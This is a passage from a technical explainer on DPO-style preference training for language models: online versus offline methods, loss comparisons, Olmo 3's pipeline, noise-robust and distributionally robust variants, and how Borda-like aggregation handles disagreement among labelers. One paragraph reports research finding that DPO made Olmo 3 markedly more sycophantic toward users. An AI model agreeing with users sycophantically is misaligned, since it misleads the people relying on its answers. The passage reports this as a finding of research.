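In their tests, online versions of DPO and IPO had no consistent advantage over offline versions once each method had well-chosen settings. In the online versions, the current policy writes two responses and a reward model picks the better one. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 84.3% of comparisons offline and 81.7% online. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, IPO won 72.8% offline and 74.8% online. An earlier paper, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), found a clearer benefit from adding online data to DPO. Results improved according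 to both GPT-4 and a "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The labels in such experiments come from a reward model, so the benefit of online training probably depends on how good that model is.

### Ultra-DPO

Ultra-DPO combines human labels on old responses with estimated labels on new ones, and takes the estimates from DPO's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. With ρ(y) again standing for the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training, the quantity to maximise is

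log σ(β₁ρ(y_w) − β₁ρ(y_l)) + λ · E[r̂(y) − β₂ρ(y)].

The first part is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. The second is an average over new responses from the policy, where r̂(y) equals β₁ρ(y) but counts as a fixed score, so no gradient flows through it. The gradient of the second part is

λ(β₁ − β₂) · E[ρ(y) ∇log π(y | x)].

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is zero. If β₁ is larger, as in the versions that worked best, the policy becomes even more likely to write the responses that training has already made more likely.

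Suppose β₁ is 0.05 and the policy writes two new summaries of the beach post. Training on human pairs has raised the log-probability of the first by 6 and the second by 2, so their implicit rewards are 0.3 and 0.1. As in group relative policy optimization, the method subtracts the average, which leaves +0.1 and −0.1. Apart from the β₂ penalty, the update makes the first summary more likely and the second less likely, although nobody has compared them. When training starts, every ρ is zero and the extra term has no effect, so the human pairs determine the initial direction of training.

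Ultra-DPO won an average of 87.8% of comparisons over three runs on HH-RLHF, compared with 84.3% for DPO. When trained on half of the human labels, it still beat every other method trained on all of them. With a Llama-based model and a different dataset, Ultra-DPO won 69.3% and DPO 65.8%. GPT-5.2 judged all the comparisons, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement.

The estimated labels are only slightly better than guessing. He and colleagues sampled pairs of new responses and compared the implicit reward's choice with GPT-5.2's. The two agreed on 60% of pairs early in training and on 55% at the end. This is enough to help if the extra term has a small weight, but the method is sensitive to that weight:

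| Weight λ | Highest win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

A weight of 0.03 worked in all their experiments, but the model collapses at values not far from it. He and colleagues also caution that the method cannot fully make up for sparse or unrepresentative preference data, because it extends what the policy has learned from the people in the dataset and has no other information about anyone else.

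### Does the choice of loss matter?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report an improvement over earlier losses, but they use different models, data and tests. Li compared many of these losses in about 240 training runs, using the same code and models from the same family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One part of the study compared plain DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None of the variants was significantly better than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons.

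This doesn't show that all the variants are equally good. With only five runs per method, the study could easily have missed real gains of a few points. ORPO scored highest, with 53.9% of test problems correct, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO fell short of the corrected significance threshold. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower.

The ranking changed with model size. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in the main comparison. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is in the required format.

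| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimization | 58.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO rose from last place to first, and supervised fine-tuning fell from second place to last. Some of this reversal comes from formatting. Under lenient scoring, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five.

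SimPO's poor result at the smaller size may also come from its settings. Li used a scale of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, so the chosen response reaches the margin only if its typical probability per token is about 150 times that of the rejected one. He and colleagues searched scales from 0.5 to 2.5. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned several of SimPO's settings, and SimPO came within about one point of DPO, which raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 general benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4.

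Li's study is only indirect evidence about human preferences, because the models trained on school mathematics, using pairs made from their own answers, and each test problem had one correct solution. Even within mathematics, the differences between methods did not carry over to harder problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on the school problems but by only 0.5 points on competition problems.

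*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on tasks closer to everyday preferences, namely summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless responses in dialogues. The comparison took more than 3,500 runs and over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. Each algorithm got the same computing budget to tune its settings. The trained model had 2 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model compared its responses with those of the fine-tuned model from which training started.

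DPO won 69% of comparisons on both tasks. Group relative policy optimization won 75% on summaries and 68% on dialogues, while PPO won 58% and 59%. IPO matched DPO on summaries but won only 51% on dialogues. With 200 prompts per comparison, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The differences among the best methods are therefore small compared with the uncertainty, but PPO's deficit is harder to explain that way. DPO was trained online in this study, so its good results are weak evidence of how well it would do when trained on a fixed set of old responses.

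In earlier studies, by contrast, PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, and larger reward models improved results, according to Spangher and colleagues' summary of a series that includes *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The small reward model that Spangher and colleagues used may have worsened PPO's results, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because group relative policy optimization used the same reward model and did well.

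### What a fully documented model did

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and the model from every stage of training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers trained the reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning using a method based on group relative policy optimization. They kept DPO because reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

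DPO also needed little computing. For the 32-billion-parameter model, each run used 64 H100 GPUs, and trying all the learning rates took about 18 hours, so one run used at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The developers later extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 times as much. The DPO stage still lasted several days because the computing cluster was unstable.

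Model size, rather than human choice, determined which response in each pair was preferred. In the dataset that *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes for the smaller reasoning model, each chosen response came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good either response is. Such pairs can improve a model even when imitating the better responses no longer helps it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, even pairs from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters improved one with 8 billion. DPO used in this way mainly teaches skill, because the labels record which model is larger, not what different users want.

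The scores of the 32-billion-parameter model show what each stage contributed:

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Extended reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Chat, judged by an AI model (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

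AlpacaEval is the closest of these to a test of preferences. DPO raised its score by 9.5 points. The first round of reinforcement learning removed 4.4 of those points and the extension removed the other 5.1, even though the training included some general chat. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had no extension, kept its improvement.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Preference pairs built from a large and a small model's responses increased sycophancy more than pairs judged by a GPT model.

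DPO on pairs reused from Olmo 3 at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, or experts. A balancing mechanism spreads the work among the experts, but its settings suited the much faster learning of earlier stages, and during DPO it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, this figure fell to 5%, and DPO made the model more helpful without harming its reasoning.

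## How do robust variants handle wrong labels and shifting populations?

The losses described so far fit the recorded choices without accounting for how reliable they are. A labeler who prefers the fuller summary of the beach post may click on the other one by mistake. Even a careful labeler's vote gives little information about how many other people would have made the same choice. Accurate labels can also be misleading if the labelers differ from the model's users. Researchers have developed separate remedies for flipped labels, uncertain labels and population shift. Some of these remedies conflict, because a mistake and a minority's honest choice look the same in the data.

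### Flipped labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models mistakes as random flips, where every pair has the same probability ε, below one half, of being recorded with the opposite of the true choice. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random corresponds to ε = 0.05, since a random answer is right half the time.

Call the gap between the two implicit rewards the margin, M = βρ(y_w) − βρ(y_l). The DPO loss for a pair is L(w, l) = −log σ(M). With the label reversed it would be L(l, w) = −log σ(−M), which is larger by exactly M. Practitioners were already using a conservative loss, also known as label smoothing, which mixes the two:

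(1 − ε) L(w, l) + ε L(l, w).

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this does not recover the loss that clean labels would have given. Their robust DPO loss does so on average, by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example of the beach post, the margin was 1, so L(w, l) is 0.313 and L(l, w) is 1.313. With ε = 0.1, the robust loss is (0.9 × 0.313 − 0.1 × 1.313)/0.8 = 0.188. For a flipped label, it is 1.438. With nine correct labels for every flipped one, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, the same as the DPO loss on clean data.

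| | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the label is correct | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.188 |
| Loss if the label is flipped | 1.313 | 1.213 | 1.438 |
| Average with 10% flips | 0.413 | 0.493 | 0.313 |

The correction also applies to the updates. At this margin, DPO on clean labels pushes the two summaries apart with a weight of 0.27. With 10% of labels flipped, the wrong labels cancel part of this push, reducing the average weight to 0.17. The conservative loss reduces it further, to 0.09. The robust loss restores it to 0.27 by making every update larger, including those from wrong labels.

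The conservative loss adds a penalty of εM to the DPO loss, where M is the margin. On a pair with one recorded choice, training therefore stops widening the margin at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The robust loss instead subtracts a multiple of M, so on such a pair it keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. This aggravates the problem with unanimous labels that IPO was designed to solve. Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this unlimited growth in their proofs by bounding the policy's parameters.

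Neither loss needs an extra pass through the network, but label noise makes the data less informative. According to the same analysis, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. A GPT-2 model continued the first 20 tokens of a review, and a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the result was served as the ground truth. The researchers kept 10,000 training pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for the conservative loss, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Applying the same correction to a reward model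 raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ε set to 0.1, the improvement in win rate over the fine-tuned model was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for the conservative loss.

The noise in the film-review test matched the method's assumptions, but real mistakes are probably more common on difficult pairs. Nobody knows ε in advance, either. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2 as a rule of thumb. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers implies an ε of about 0.16 if every disagreement was a mistake. If the disagreements were differences in taste, the correction would remove real preferences.

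### Training for the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for users who differ from the labelers. It minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance δ of the observed one:

min over π of max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ δ of the average of L under Q,

where P is the distribution of the training data and D measures distance. One can picture an opponent who knows the current policy and changes the data to make its loss as high as possible, within the limit δ. The resulting worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss for any population inside the set.

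*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO with two measures of distance. In KLDPO, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the opponent can only reweight comparisons already in the dataset. The worst-case weight of a comparison is proportional to exp(L/τ), where L is its loss and a smaller τ corresponds to a larger set of distributions. Training computes the losses as usual, reweights them and takes an ordinary gradient step, so the method should add little computation.

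The reweighting can be extreme. With τ = 0.1, a comparison with a loss of 1.313 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.313. For their larger models, Xu and colleagues used τ values as low as 0.005, where a loss difference of only 0.01 changes the weight sevenfold.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. The opponent can therefore also alter the examples slightly. Searching over all such changes is impractical, so Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by

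average of L + δ · √(average of ‖∇_z L‖²),

where ∇_z L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the example z. The second term penalises a policy whose loss would change sharply if the data changed a little. Training on this term means differentiating a gradient, which takes more computing. Xu and colleagues tried only KLDPO on their largest model, because of limited computing power.

The theorem behind the WDPO shortcut applies when δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. That suits sampling error, which also shrinks with more data, but not a real difference between labelers and users, which remains when developers collect more comparisons from the same labelers. WDPO's guarantees are also weaker than DPO's. For a simplified class of policies, the bound on the error in the policy's parameters falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving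 the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. It is an open question whether a better analysis could close this gap.

Xu and colleagues simulated population shift with reward models. In one experiment, GPT-2 learned from choices that mostly favored text expressing fear, and the test criterion then moved gradually towards anger. DPO did best near the training criterion but became much worse as the criterion moved, while the robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, stayed stable. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from choices based on two qualities at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test measures, three of which were not used in training.

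The researchers also trained models on an overall reward score and tested them on general benchmarks, which don't represent a different group of users. With 8 billion parameters, KLDPO at τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on following checkable instructions (75% against 62%) and mathematics (22% against 3%), but lower on multistep reasoning (36% against 44%). The DPO baseline may have been unusually weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same Llama model with plain DPO on other data and got 75% for instructions and 20% for mathematics.

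### DPO-PRO: doubt about the labels alone

An opponent who can change the prompts, responses and labels may concentrate on prompts that hardly anyone would write. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes training too cautious. Developers control which prompts and responses enter the dataset, so the main uncertainty is about the labels. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, lets the opponent change only the probability that people prefer one response to the other.

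This requires an estimate q of that probability for each pair, instead of a single choice. It can come from several labelers' votes, repeated answers from an AI judge, or a reward model. The opponent may replace q with any p for which (p − q)² ≤ δq(1 − q). (Kim and colleagues write ρ for δ.) If the policy's implicit reward is higher for the first response, the worst choice is

p = q − √(δq(1 − q)),

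and if it is lower, the minus becomes a plus. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 move to the nearest end. The loss is then pL(1, 2) + (1 − p)L(2, 1), where L(1, 2) is the DPO loss with the first response as the chosen one.

Suppose that 90% of people prefer the fuller summary of the beach post, and δ = 0.1. In the worst case, that share falls to 80.5%, which lowers the target margin in training from 2.2 to 1.4. If only 60% prefer the fuller summary, the worst case is 44.5%, so the opponent can reverse the majority. The best margin is then zero, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two summaries. With this δ, the same happens for any split closer than about 65 to 35.

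The formula uses only quantities that DPO already computes. Kim and colleagues call the added computation negligible, although they give no timings. The method does need more labels, because one vote per pair is not enough to estimate q. If q is 0 or 1, DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Replacing a label of 1 with 1 − ε changes this, but for every pair that the policy ranks correctly, the result is the conservative loss with a larger ε.

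In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. They treated a reward model's preferences as the true ones and mixed in reversed preferences at rates of 30% or 60%. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen response. Dr. DPO is an earlier distributionally robust variant.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
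|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The results don't fully support the paper's claim that DPO-PRO performs better at every noise level. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO scored below DPO at every δ tested. DPO also did better without noise when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. DPO-PRO's advantage is clearest at 60% noise, where most labels are wrong and a method does better by learning less from them.

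In the second test, a public health task, a Llama model wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls to mothers in India. An AI judge compared each of 9,500 pairs ten times to estimate q. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Strangely, adding noise nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate. The paper gives no error margins, so chance may explain part of the difference.

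### TPO: groups, prompts and labels together

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, lets the opponent change how common each group of examples is, alter the prompts, and flip some of the labels, with a separate limit on each. Training gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses, which protects the worst-served group if the groups are known. To alter the prompts, it adds a small disturbance to the vectors that represent the words, in the direction that raises the loss most.

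For the labels, the opponent can flip up to a fraction δ of each pair's label probability. The worst-case loss has an exact form:

−log σ(M) + δ · max(M, 0).

This loss equals the conservative loss with ε = δ when the policy ranks a pair correctly, and plain DPO when it ranks the pair wrongly. Training therefore pushes the margin toward log((1 − δ)/δ), which is 4.6 for δ = 0.01, 2.2 for δ = 0.1 and zero once δ reaches 0.5.

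Jian and Yang used short social media texts to train models to favor completions that a reward model scored mostly for fear. They then measured how often the models ranked pairs of completions in the preferred order. One test changed the criterion to mostly anger. Another made the same change, used synonyms in the prompts, and changed the mix of six groups, which came from automatically clustering the texts. The figures are averages over three runs.

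| Model and method | No shift | Changed criterion | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, DPO | 86.9% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B, WDPO | 84.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 0.5B, TPO | 87.0% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 1B, DPO | 88.8% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Llama 1B, WDPO | 87.5% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama 1B, TPO | 90.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

TPO helped the Qwen model only when there was a shift, as one would expect from robustness to shift. It helped the Llama model at least as much without any shift, so some of the benefit is probably ordinary protection against overfitting. WDPO did worse than DPO on the Llama model in every column, unlike in the results of Xu and colleagues. The changed criterion was also a mild test, since DPO lost only two to four points when the emphasis moved from fear to anger. This suggests that the two criteria rarely conflicted on these pairs.

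A separate experiment flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Robust DPO did best when the flips were random. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. Robust DPO's correction depends on the flips being random, so knowing how errors arise can matter as much as knowing how many there are.

TPO took 14.9 minutes longer than DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two H100 GPUs, or about half a GPU-hour in total. The disturbed prompts added roughly ten of those minutes, the group weights 3.5 and the label penalty about one. On general benchmarks, the average scores for DPO, WDPO, Dr. DPO and TPO were within one point of each other.

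### Is a 60/40 split a mistake?

Several of these methods group error with disagreement. Kim and colleagues list human subjectivity as a source of noise, alongside irrational behavior. Jian and Yang use a single limit to cover label changes from both noisy feedback and differences in people's values. A companion paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), gives "prioritize older individuals" as an example of an ambiguous goal. Two health workers with different age cutoffs for "older" would disagree about which reward function is better, although neither has made a mistake.

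Suppose that 60% of votes on a pair go to response A and 40% to response B. This could happen because everyone prefers A but presses the wrong button 40% of the time, because everyone finds A very slightly better and chooses almost at random, or because 60% of people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. Each method gives the same result in all three cases. The table shows how much each method multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A instead of B, if training on many votes reaches the optimum at β = 0.1.

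| Method | Factor in favor of A |
|---|---|
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 1,024 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 165 |
| DPO | 58 |
| Conservative loss, ε = 0.1 | 25 |
| TPO's label penalty, δ = 0.1 | 5 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 1 |

Robust DPO treats part of the vote for B as error, which increases A's lead. If the assumed error rate ε were 0.4, it would treat the whole vote for B as error and train the model toward never writing B. This is right if the votes for B were mistakes, but if they came from people who wanted B, the method removes a minority's preference as if it were noise.

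The cautious losses reduce A's lead, which disadvantages people who want B less but still doesn't represent them. DPO-PRO keeps the reference model's odds, which depend on earlier training data rather than either group's wishes. Pairs on which people disagree also have less influence than pairs on which they agree, so the model learns mostly from the least controversial questions.

KLDPO gives extra weight to the choices that the current policy predicts badly. Once the policy favors response A over response B, these include every vote for B. The extra weight helps a minority whose preferences the policy fits poorly, but it also increases the influence of wrong labels. A vote for B has the same loss whether it was a mistake or a considered choice, so no formula that uses only the loss can separate the two.

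One way to tell labeling errors from real disagreement is to show the same people the same pair again after some time. If they all prefer A but make independent errors 40% of the time, their two answers will match in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). If they are firmly divided, their answers will nearly always match. The test cannot settle every case, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions may make the same mistake twice.

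A person's other choices can also help distinguish mistakes from real preferences. If people who chose the shorter response in one comparison also choose shorter ones in others, they probably prefer brevity, since independent mistakes would not form such a pattern. Researchers can also point out a fact that labelers may have missed, such as an invented detail in a summary, and ask them to vote again. Votes that change were probably mistakes, and any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect different preferences. None of these checks is possible when a dataset has only one anonymous vote per pair.

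## What does a single reward learn when people disagree?

When a dataset contains one anonymous vote per pair of responses, training has to combine everyone's choices into one score per response. A reward model fitted to these pooled comparisons ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the same rule for ranking election candidates in the 18th century.

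### The Borda theorem

Take a single prompt, and let D be the distribution from which developers draw the responses for comparison. Let P(y ≻ z) be the chance that a random person prefers y to z, with a tie counting as half. The Borda score of y is its average chance of winning:

B(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Training then minimises the average, over pairs drawn from D, of

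−P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = B(y).

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. It is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. In DPO, the implicit reward βρ(y) replaces r(y), so the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) puts responses in the same order, as Shirali and colleagues also prove.

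The fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate exactly, but they can be wrong about individual pairs. In the earlier example, half the population scored three responses 8, 4 and 0, and the other half was indifferent. If all three responses are equally common in the data, the best fit predicts that the first beats the second 68% of the time and the third 81% of the time. The true figures are 74% and 75%, but the first response's average win rate is 74.5% in both cases.

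According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation for the average win rate already appears in work by Zermelo, and Bradley, Terry and Ford later rediscovered it. All four assumed that choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Later work on voting and ranking dropped this assumption. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF. They treat disagreement as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the criterion named in the instructions, or the day of the week.

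They also show that a single reward can miss how strongly people feel. If people choose without error and all responses are equally common in the data, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in each person's own ranking. A percentile reflects how many alternatives a person likes less, but not how much less. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

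Borda scores and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from a response's average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition fails when some responses divide people more than others. The two rankings can then differ even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

Anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to recover people's average reward, so a different fitting method would not solve the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for just two people and two responses. For any algorithm, there are two people whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from its output.

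### The summary-length example

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of user, who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

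Suppose people choose with η = 1. Between a medium and a short summary, types A and C each pick the medium one 73% of the time, and type B picks it 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, and by symmetry the medium summary does equally well against the long one. It therefore ranks first, although its average utility is a quarter lower than that of either alternative. Type B loses three points when the medium summary replaces the short one, while A and C gain one point each, but the logistic curve flattens, so B's strong preference does not outweigh their two weak ones.

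The result also depends on how decisively people choose. At η = 0.5, the medium summary wins 47.6% of its comparisons and ranks last, as it does by average utility. At η = 2, it wins 58.8%. When choices are very noisy, the relevant part of the logistic curve is nearly straight, so win rates follow average utilities. More careful labelers with the same utilities would therefore make the ranking worse in this example.

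The medium summary has only a small lead at η = 1, and that lead has little effect on the policy. If the reference model writes all three lengths equally often, DPO at β = 0.1 raises the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36%. A policy trained on the average utilities would reduce that share to under 2%. The main harm in this case is that training fails to move the model towards what people value.

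### Dependence on the alternatives

The Borda score depends on the distribution D, so the ranking depends on which responses the developers chose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first, but it beats the first only 50.2% of the time. The first beats the third in 57% of comparisons, while the second beats it in 52%, so sampling the third more often helps the first relative to the second. If the first two are equally common, the second response has the highest Borda score when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first has the highest when the third makes up 4%.

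More data would measure these scores more precisely, but the scores would still depend on D. When developers reuse a public dataset, the ranking reflects how well a response does against whatever other models wrote.

To see how often this could matter for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They divided respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. They then used these rewards to calculate Borda scores, first with all answers equally common as alternatives and then with other mixes. Changing the mix could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136.

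In half of the 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23) was enough to change the ranking. However, the researchers used optimisation to find the most effective shifts, and many other shifts of the same size would leave the ranking unchanged.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the alternatives were equally common, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A shift of 0.2 in the mix of alternatives was enough to change which answer had the highest Borda score.

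The Borda order and the average-reward order matched for most questions, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The comparisons were simulated, and each group had a single reward function, so disagreement within a party counted as noise. The analysis shows that the ranking can depend on the alternatives under realistic patterns of opinion, but it does not measure how often this happens in preference datasets for language models.

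### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, which changes the mix of alternatives without anyone intending it. Suppose that the young man from the beach post asks a chatbot for advice, and that the candidate replies are a packing list, some reassurance and a joke. An invented population ranks them as follows:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
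|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | List | Reassurance | Joke |
| 25% | List | Joke | Reassurance |
| 40% | Reassurance | Joke | List |

The list beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. The reassurance wins 40% of comparisons with the list and 75% with the joke, for an average of 57.5%, so the list ranks first. If we add a second version of the joke with one word changed, the list still averages 60%, but the reassurance now has two jokes to beat and its average rises to 63%. The reassurance then ranks first, even though a majority still prefers the list to every other reply.

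Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is not robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a near-copy of a response can noticeably change the learned rewards. Developers therefore have to check for near-duplicates whenever they add data, and anyone who can add responses can manipulate the result.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much it differs from the others. They represent responses as points in a space, for example using the vectors a language model computes for them. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response, so unusual responses get more weight than those in crowded regions. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If each distinct reply in the example accounts for a third of the space, the two jokes share a third and get a sixth each, and the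 list ranks first again.

The weighted method is provably robust if people's preferences change only gradually from one point in the space to the next. Procaccia and colleagues also tested it on answers to a single prompt, using language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. But Halpern and colleagues point out that developers still have to decide which responses count as close. The method also keeps the Borda rule, replacing only the sampled mix of alternatives with one that covers the chosen space evenly.

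### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score. A reward model may not preserve this order if it cannot score each response independently. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that improves the fit for one pair also changes the scores of other responses.

Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, using r = a · formality + b · accuracy. All labelers value accuracy and always choose the response they prefer. Of them, 90% value a point of formality more than a point of accuracy, and the other 10% dislike formality. The dataset has two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, one response is two points more formal than the other and equally accurate. In the second, one response is one point more formal but one point less accurate. In both kinds, 90% of labelers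 choose the more formal response.

The Bradley-Terry model converts 90% into a score gap of log 9, or 2.2, for both kinds of pairs, so 2a = 2.2 and a − b = 2.2, which gives a = 1.1 and b = −1.1. The fitted reward penalises accuracy, although every labeler values it. This happens because a 90% majority produces the same score gap however large the difference in formality is. b remains negative even if, for every hundred pairs of each kind, the dataset also includes ten pairs that differ only in accuracy, by one point, and everyone chooses the more accurate response. The reward model then ranks these unanimous pairs in the wrong order.

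Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such reversals can occur with linear reward models, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the proof covers a broad family of convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with a similar one would not rule out reversals. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer reward models. These theorems show that reversals are possible but don't establish how common they are. People rarely agree perfectly in practice, but a method that can override unanimous preferences may also override those of large majorities.

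### How optimisation sharpens a majority

Even if a reward model captures the split in opinion exactly, the policy trained on it may not reflect that split. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and 60% of people prefer the first. The gap between their scores is log(0.6/0.4). Dividing this gap by β gives the best policy's log-odds of writing the first response, so the odds are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). The table shows how often the policy writes the more popular response.

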